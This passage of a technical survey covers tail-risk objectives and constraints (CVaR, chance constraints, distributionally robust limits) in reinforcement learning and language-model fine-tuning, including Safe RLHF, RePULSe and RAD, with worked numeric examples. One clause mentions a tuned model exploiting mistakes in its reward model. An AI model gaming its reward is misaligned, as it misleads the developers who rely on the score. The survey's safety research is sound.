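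CVaR solutions can be more conservative at ordinary values of α. In a simulated network of factories and distribution centres, the CVaR solution supplied about 1.12 times the optimal amounts when demand was light-tailed and 1.93 times when it was heavy-tailed, although γ was 3.

Deo and Murthy also found that the CVaR solution is too large by roughly the same factor everywhere, so a planner can get a nearly optimal plan by scaling it down until the violation probability just reaches α. This requires computing the violation probability accurately, and it doesn't carry over directly to neural networks because their parameters have no similar scale to reduce.

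### Reinforcement learning with a limit on CVaR

Chow and colleagues trained policies to minimise an expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a second cost within a limit. Call one run of the policy a trajectory, with ordinary cost G and limited cost J. Using the threshold formula, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathbb{E}[G]+\lambda\left(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}(J-\eta)_+-c\right)$$

They write α for 1 minus the worst fraction and β for the limit. At each iteration, the program runs the current policy N times and makes three updates, with step sizes ζ. Here, s is the share of trajectories whose J is at least η.

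$$\eta\leftarrow\eta+\zeta_\eta\,\lambda\left(\frac{s}{\alpha}-1\right)$$

$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\zeta_w}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(G_j+\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(J_j-\eta)_+\right)\nabla\log P_w(j)$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left\{0,\ \lambda+\zeta_\lambda\left(\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(J_j-\eta)_+-c\right)\right\}$$

Here P_w(j) is the probability of trajectory j under the policy. The η update moves the threshold towards the VaR. The policy update makes high-cost trajectories less likely, with an extra penalty for those whose cost exceeds the threshold. The multiplier update is the usual one, applied to the estimated CVaR.

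Suppose ten trajectories have values of J equal to A's losses, with α = 0.2, c = 1.0 and η = 0.6. Two of the values exceed η, so s equals α and η does not change. The estimated CVaR is 0.6 + (0.3 + 2.4)/2 = 1.95, so λ rises by 0.95 times its step size. In the policy update, the trajectory with J = 3.0 receives an added penalty of 12λ, the one with J = 0.9 receives 1.5λ, and the others receive none. If the values of J later matched C's losses and η had adjusted, the estimated CVaR would be 0.925, which is below c, and λ would start to fall.

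The algorithm updates the threshold on the fastest schedule and the multiplier on the slowest, so the slower quantities stay nearly fixed while each faster one adjusts. It also caps λ, and doubles the cap if λ converges to it. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if some policy stays strictly within the limit.

The best action may depend on the cost so far, because a step that is harmless early on could push a high-cost trajectory further into the tail. Their actor-critic algorithms, which learn from each step instead of waiting for whole trajectories, therefore give the policy a running record of how much more cost can accumulate before the threshold is reached.

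They tested the algorithms on a buyer who must decide when to accept a fluctuating price, with a limit of 3 and a worst fraction of 5%:

| Training | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories, no limit | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Whole trajectories, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.82 | 4.01 |

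Both CVaR-limited policies ended well below the limit, so they gave up more average performance than it required. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima. The chance-constrained actor-critic policy had a VaR of 2.30, within the limit, but a higher CVaR than the policy trained without a limit. The experiment used 500,000 sample trajectories, even though the problem lasts at most 20 steps.

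Later methods extend the idea to deep networks. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) lists their weaknesses. One method assumes normally distributed costs, an assumption that can fail when tails are heavy. Others can learn only from data generated by the current policy, so they need more data.

A tail limit may also be unattainable. On the navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger or tail-aware constraint. Tightening them drove returns towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130, against a budget of 25. On two simulated walking and running tasks, several methods brought the tail within budget and kept returns high, including an ordinary limit on the mean set below the real budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends more on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that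 are both safe and rewarding than on the form of the constraint.

### Limits that hold for every distribution in a set

A constraint that holds on the training data can fail on new data. Suppose an engineer limits the mean loss and training ends with a model exactly at the limit. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that, under standard conditions, the model's true mean loss is within the limit only about half the time, even with a very large data set.

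Their remedy is a distributionally robust constraint, which must hold for every distribution in a set around the training data:

$$\max_{D(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w)]\ \le\ c$$

DRO minimises the left side, whereas here the engineer limits it and can minimise something else. With the shrinking χ² set described earlier (ρ = 1.35/n), the left side is about the mean plus 1.645 standard errors, and the probability that the true mean is within the limit approaches 95% as the data set grows.

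For the ten losses, this robust mean is 1.03 for A, 0.803 for B and 0.79 for C. All three models meet an ordinary limit of 0.8 on the mean, so the engineer would choose A. Only C meets the robust version. (Ten examples are too few for the 95% figure to be accurate.)

Xue and colleagues train with a multiplier on the worst-case loss, which takes a similar amount of computation to DRO. Several limits are less likely to all hold than a single one. For example, if two independent limits each hold with 90% probability, both hold with 81% probability. The proof also assumes a unique best model, which a neural network generally lacks.

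*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) also protects against a change in the distribution, by requiring each chance constraint to hold under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set. Such constraints are generally non-convex. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) shows that CVaR again gives the best of a class of convex approximations.

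The set can also consist of all distributions with a given mean m and standard deviation σ. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this set in reinforcement learning. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance constraint holds for every distribution in it if

$$m+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha}-1}\ \le\ c$$

At α = 0.2, the left side is the mean plus two standard deviations. This is 2.26 for A, 0.955 for B and 1.035 for C, so only B meets a limit of 1.0. Tangri and Calliess chose this condition because estimates of CVaR and of the violation rate become unstable when α is small, whereas the mean and variance use every trajectory. Their method was the only one in their comparison that reliably met the chance constraint in all three test environments. But the condition is strict, requiring a margin of almost ten standard deviations at α = 0.01, compared with 2.3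 if the costs are normally distributed.

Other sets can be stricter still. If a chance constraint with α = 0.01 must hold for every distribution in a KL set with ρ = 0.1, the violation probability under the original distribution must be below about one in six million. For a χ² set of the same size, it must be below about one in 2,200. In Deo and Murthy's network, this KL set raised costs by 33% at a 95% reliability target and by 120% at 99.2% when demand was light-tailed. When demand was heavy-tailed, the increases were 235% and 9,067%.

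Planners who know the distribution of demand at each location, but not how the demands depend on one another, can use a set with a much lower cost. Allowing every possible dependence between locations raises the cost by at most a constant factor, however small α is.

### The violations that remain

A model can satisfy a tail constraint exactly and still break the underlying limit on some inputs. With α = 0.01, up to ten million of a billion requests may have losses above c. Boero and colleagues require the limit to hold with probability one, which they describe as a chance constraint with a permitted violation rate of zero.

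A chance constraint also does not bound how severe violations are. A CVaR limit bounds severity only loosely, as derived earlier, so rare failures can still be very severe.

Krokhmal and colleagues point out that CVaR limits at several values of α can control the tail more closely. In the running example, adding a limit of 1.0 on CVaR at α = 0.1 excludes C and leaves only B. Using a reference model's CVaRs as the limits at every α gives a stochastic dominance constraint, which the next section covers.

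A smaller α permits fewer violations but requires more data. One general method enforces the limit on every case in a random sample. For a convex problem with 200 variables and α = 0.01, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that 285,063 cases are enough for 99% confidence that the solution meets the chance constraint. This number grows with the number of variables and at least in proportion to 1/α.

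## Tail objectives and tail constraints in language-model training

Developers tune language models partly by reinforcement learning, so they can apply tail objectives and constraints to the text a model writes. The main change from earlier sections is that the loss comes from a second neural network, which is trained on people's judgements to score each answer. The loss is the negative of that score.

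The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then show people two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x, ask which is better, and train a reward model r to predict the choice:

$$\Pr(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to maximise

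$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the model before this last stage. The KL penalty stops the model from drifting so far that it exploits mistakes in the reward model or loses its fluency.

The expected reward is an average over prompts and the model's possible answers to each one. The tail can therefore consist of rare bad answers to ordinary prompts, prompts the model usually handles badly, or groups of users it serves badly, such as speakers of a minority dialect.

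Which of these counts depends on how the engineer computes the tail. Suppose A's ten losses, in order, are the negative rewards of two answers to each of five prompts. With α = 0.5, CVaR over all ten answers is 1.02, and the tail contains no answer to the first two prompts. Averaging the loss of the worse answer to each prompt instead gives 0.82 and weights every prompt equally.

### Fine-tuning on the worst outputs

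Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replace the average reward in RLHF with CVaR over all outputs together. A standard way to estimate its gradient is to sample B outputs with rewards Rᵢ, find the threshold q below which the worst fraction lies, and compute

$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{R_i\le q}(R_i-q)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

This leaves out a correction for outputs sampled from a different distribution. With A's losses as negative rewards and α = 0.2, q is −0.9. The output with a reward of −3.0 gets a factor of −2.1/2 = −1.05, and the other nine get zero. The factor is never positive, so training makes bad outputs less likely but never directly reinforces good ones.

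Chaudhary and colleagues deal with this by starting from a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text and by introducing risk aversion gradually. Early updates use the whole batch. Later updates use only the outputs with the lowest rewards, and the share of the batch kept shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches the target fraction.

The experiments used GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on two tasks, finishing film reviews positively and continuing toxic comments without toxicity. In the GPT-2 tests, the risk-averse model scored better than one trained with ordinary RLHF. Its advantage was largest on the most negative or toxic prompts, so the tail here consists more of hard prompts than of unlucky answers to easy ones.

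In one of the paper's examples, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The continuation from ordinary RLHF scored −1.50 for sentiment. The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved" and scored 0.69. A positive continuation is the task's goal and can improve the tail score, but this one contradicts the start of the review.

### One model for many worst fractions

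A model trained this way is optimised for one value of α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a model that takes α as an input, so that a hospital could choose a smaller value than a creative-writing service. They compute CVaR separately for each prompt and average the results over prompts.

The algorithm uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula instead of sorting. Each training step draws prompts and values of α, then samples several answers for each pair. A small network predicts the threshold η for each pair and is updated together with the language model. The value of α also controls a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the language model's attention layers. This adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

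The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model, trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at values in between. The table gives CVaR on two of the three tasks. The safety score is the negative of a learned harm score, and the sentiment score is the probability that a film review is positive. Higher is better for both.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
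|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Earlier method, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Earlier method, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Earlier method, α as tested | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model for every α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model almost matched separate models trained for each test. Training at α = 0.9, which is close to maximising the average, left the worst fifth of film reviews less positive than no tuning did. However, the sentiment scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.25.

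On the safety task, training at α = 0.1 gave a better result than training at α = 0.9, even when the test covered the worst 80% of answers. In theory, training at 0.9 should have done better on that test. The result probably reflects how well each training run went, so it is only weak evidence that risk aversion has no drawbacks.

Liu and colleagues offer no rule for choosing α and describe the choice as a calibration problem for any use of CVaR. They also warn that someone could select a large α to make the model less cautious, and recommend that operators in high-stakes fields restrict the range of α.

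### Searching for outputs that training rarely samples

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As training succeeds, bad outputs become rarer, so there is less signal against them. CVaR has the same problem, because it can only select from outputs the model has produced.

RePULSe, a method that Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, introduced, trains a second language model to look for these outputs. If p(y) is the main model's probability of an output and r(y) its reward, the second model learns to imitate the distribution

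$$\sigma(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{-t\,r(y)}$$

which favours outputs with low rewards that the main model is still fairly likely to produce. The program samples from the second model, reweights the samples to correct for imperfect imitation, and lowers their probability under the main model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own outputs continues alongside.

The distribution σ is exponential tilting applied to outputs, with −r as the loss. The gradient matches too, since

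$$\nabla\log\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-t\,r(y)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\!\left[\nabla\log p(y)\right]$$

The left side is t times the gradient of the tilted loss, and the right side is the direction in which RePULSe lowers probabilities. The method therefore minimises a weighted sum of the mean loss and the tilted loss. It adds a way to estimate the tilted loss term when the outputs that dominate it are rare.

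In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the probability of a swear word exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to lower it, reaching a much smaller value with nearly the same average reward.

Larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Every method got the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between average reward and the share of very low-reward outputs, at least where that share was small. It also seemed to make an automated attack less successful, but that test covered only ten prompts.

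These results depended on training almost to convergence. Where more updates would still have helped a lot, the ordinary methods did far better with their full number of updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to be harder on a model that starts out well behaved, as leading models do, because the second model then has few bad outputs to learn from. The paper is motivated by failures that occur once in a million outputs, but its test of the larger model sampled only 10,000 outputs per setting. A capable second model would also be dangerous if it leaked, since its purpose is to produce bad outputs.

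### Group DRO for reasoning

Training a language model on mathematics usually needs no reward model, because a program can check the final answer. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and scores each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong. From each score it then subtracts the average for that problem, and it divides the result by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, that answer gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. GRPO treats problems the same regardless of difficulty.

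In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) of Tencent AI Lab group problems by difficulty during training. They measure difficulty by how often at least one of eight answers to a problem is right, so problems move between groups as the model improves.

The weights on the groups then rise exponentially with each group's recent average loss, much as in group DRO. In its idealised form, the method minimises

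$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_b e^{\eta L_b}$$

where L_b is the average loss of group b. Apart from a constant, this is exponential tilting over groups, a smooth substitute for the worst group's loss.

The table compares this method with GRPO on three sizes of Qwen3 model. The first three result columns show pass@8, the percentage of problems for which at least one of eight answers is right. The last two show the average accuracy of single answers on AIME, the competition on which all three models scored lowest.

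| Model | pass@8, GRPO | pass@8, group weights | Relative gain | AIME, GRPO | AIME, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 9.7% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 13.1% | 11.3 | 12.9 |
| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 9.0% | 14.4 | 16.0 |

The pass@8 gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. They come from each run's best checkpoint, which may inflate all the figures. On AIME, the gain was about 1.5 points for every model.

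None of these figures is a worst-group result. Panaganti and colleagues report one only in what they call a toy validation, a small separate study on the MATH benchmark. In that study, single-answer accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with their method.

The method may not concentrate on the hardest problems. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, they score the same, so GRPO gives each a weight of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by a large group weight. The group loss is the negative of GRPO's objective plus a KL penalty, not a failure rate. Because the answer weights for each problem average zero, a group that always fails needn't have a high loss. Later in training, the largest group weights went to problems with success rates of roughly 60% to 90%, a range that Panaganti and colleagues call the reasoning frontier,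 where the model can still learn efficiently.

A second method in the paper varies the number of answers sampled per problem, keeping the average at four, and leaves the group weights unchanged. It gave relative gains of 9.2% to 10.6%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from directing computation to where it is most informative, which is useful but differs from protecting the worst group.

### Safe RLHF and its limit on average cost

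A developer can also treat harmlessness as a constraint. The limits on individual preference pairs described earlier reduced a Llama model's largest losses, but they applied to a fixed training set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so a limit has to apply to answers that nobody has labelled.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model C on the harmlessness comparisons and safety marks. C's scores are meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones.

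They first state the aim as a limit on every answer:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for every prompt and answer}$$

They then explain that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, and replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. Training enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

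With the second formula, safe answers can make up for harmful ones. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 30, the average is −1.5, which meets the limit at d = 0. Raising d limits the share of harmful answers only loosely. If no cost could fall below −20, an average of −10 would still allow up to half of the answers to be harmful. A learned cost has no fixed minimum, so in general even this bound doesn't hold.

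Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B three times, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round onward. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. The multiplier balanced the two aims better than a fixed weighting of reward and cost.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several later methods that change how the limit works, including HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the model meets its limit. This requirement protects against sampling error, as the robust constraints in the previous section do, but the limit still applies to an average. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

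### Stochastic dominance and RAD

One distribution of costs is better than another under first-order stochastic dominance if, for every threshold, it puts no more probability above that threshold. For two lists of equal length, this means that after sorting both, each cost in the first list is no higher than its counterpart in the second. This condition is stricter than second-order dominance, which requires a CVaR that is no higher at every α.

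Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, base a constraint on this idea. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the model in training with a reference model, here the one that developers have before reinforcement learning starts. Write Q(u) for the cost that a share u of answers stays at or below. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q_{\pi}(u)\right)_+du\ \ge\ \kappa$$

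The left side adds up the improvements over the reference and ignores every place where the new model is worse, so meeting the constraint doesn't establish dominance.

The running example shows the gap. Let B be the reference and A the new model, with their losses as costs. A is better on the eight smallest costs, equal on the ninth and worse on the tenth, where its cost is 3.0 and B's is 1.0. The improvements add up to 3.5, or 0.35 per answer, so A meets the constraint at κ = 0.3 even though its largest cost is three times B's.

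Chittepu and colleagues state the guarantee with this gap included. For the mean, it is

$$\text{new mean}\ \le\ \text{reference mean}-\kappa+\text{average deterioration}$$

In the example, the deterioration is 2.0 on one answer in ten, which averages 0.2 over all answers, so the bound is 0.75 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.65. Without the last term, the formula would give a bound of 0.45, which is below A's actual mean of 0.60. The full reduction of κ is certain only if the new model is no worse anywhere, which Chittepu and colleagues expect to be nearly true by the end of training.

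They also allow different weights for different parts of the distribution. Weights that never decrease as costs rise give the same kind of bound for any spectral risk measure, including CVaR. With CVaR weights at α = 0.2, A would fail the test against B because A does not improve on B in the tail. But improvements in one part of the tail can still offset deteriorations in another. If A were the reference, a model whose two largest costs were 0.1 and 3.4 would meet a CVaR-weighted limit of 0.4 even though its maximum cost would be higher than A's.

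They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. The second column of the table gives the share of answers that the cost model rated as safe. The last three columns give results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged whether RAD's answer or Safe RLHF's was less harmful.

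| Method | Safe answers | RAD less harmful | Tie | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | – | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights (worst 10%) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
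| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

CVaR weights cut the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 3% and lowered the average cost of the worst tenth. However, the average cost over all answers was higher than with Safe RLHF, and the reward model rated the answers less helpful. Tail objectives usually have this drawback, and here costs outside the worst tenth carried no weight. Power and exponential weights, which give every answer some weight, produced answers about as helpful as those from Safe RLHF.

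The HarmBench results are weaker evidence for CVaR. Its lead over Safe RLHF was 3.7 percentage points, while the standard deviation across three training runs was about seven points for each figure. Power weights had a clearer lead of 9.7 points. Another tail-heavy weighting, borrowed from insurance pricing, did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. These comparisons also don't measure the absolute rate of harm, because the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful.

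### Guarantees about a single bad answer

None of these methods limits how bad one answer can be:

| Method | What training controls | Consequence for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR fine-tuning | Average reward in the worst fraction | No limit |
| RePULSe | Mean reward and tilted loss | Bad answers become rarer, by an unknown amount |
| Group DRO for reasoning | Average losses of difficulty groups | No limit |
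| Safe RLHF | Average cost | No limit |
| RAD | Total improvement over a reference | No limit |

Dai and colleagues set aside the only constraint that would apply to each answer. An ordinary language model cannot satisfy that constraint, because the model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small. If any sequence has a positive cost, the model can produce it unless the developer restricts the sampling or blocks the output afterwards.

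Full dominance would at least guarantee that harmful answers are no more common than under the reference model. But in RAD's experiment, the cost model rated 45% of the reference model's answers as unsafe, so that guarantee alone would be very weak.

The tails in these experiments are also broad. The smallest α that Liu and colleagues trained with was 0.1, and RAD's CVaR weights used the same fraction. A failure that affects one answer in a million makes up only one in 100,000 of the answers in a tail that size, so it hardly influences training unless its score is extreme.

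All the experiments used openly available models with at most 8 billion parameters. The group DRO work comes from a large company's lab, Tencent AI Lab, but Panaganti and colleagues describe it as exploratory. None of these papers provides evidence that a leading laboratory trains its main models with a tail objective or tail constraint.

### When the score is wrong

Most of these methods use a learned score to identify the tail, and the answers with the worst scores may not be the most harmful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, but only five of them are among the ten with the worst scores. At α = 0.01, the five harmless answers in the tail get half of the weight, and the other five harmful answers get none. A smaller α can't bring those five into the tail, because it can only remove answers.

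Zhao and colleagues faced this problem when they defined a bad output as one whose reward fell below a threshold. A higher threshold would have included more nonsense and irrelevant text, so they chose a low one and accepted that it would miss some undesirable outputs.

CVaR over all outputs depends on whether an answer to one prompt is worse than an answer to another, which preference comparisons can't establish. People compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Computing CVaR separately for each prompt avoids the problem, because such a shift doesn't change which answers are in that prompt's tail. Safe RLHF addresses it differently, with separate safety labels that give zero cost a fixed meaning.

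A small α can also magnify errors in the preference data. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider an adversary who reverses up to C of the K comparisons used in training. They bound their algorithm's regret, the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, lower-order terms and constants that depend on the problem, the bound is

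$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{C}{\alpha}$$

Reducing α from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term, from ordinary sampling error, by 10. It multiplies the second term, from the reversed labels, by 100, because CVaR can multiply an answer's weight by up to 1/α. The result is an upper bound and assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, so the damage in a real language model could be smaller or follow a different pattern.

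Testing with the same score that guided training can't reveal these errors, so Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4, to rate the answers for safety. By these ratings too, their single model was nearly as good as separate models trained for each α. But Gemma 4 may miss the same errors as the first scoring model, and Liu and colleagues say that human evaluation is still needed. They suggest having people score a set of answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. At α = 0.01, people would have to read 100 answers to a prompt to get one answer in the tail.
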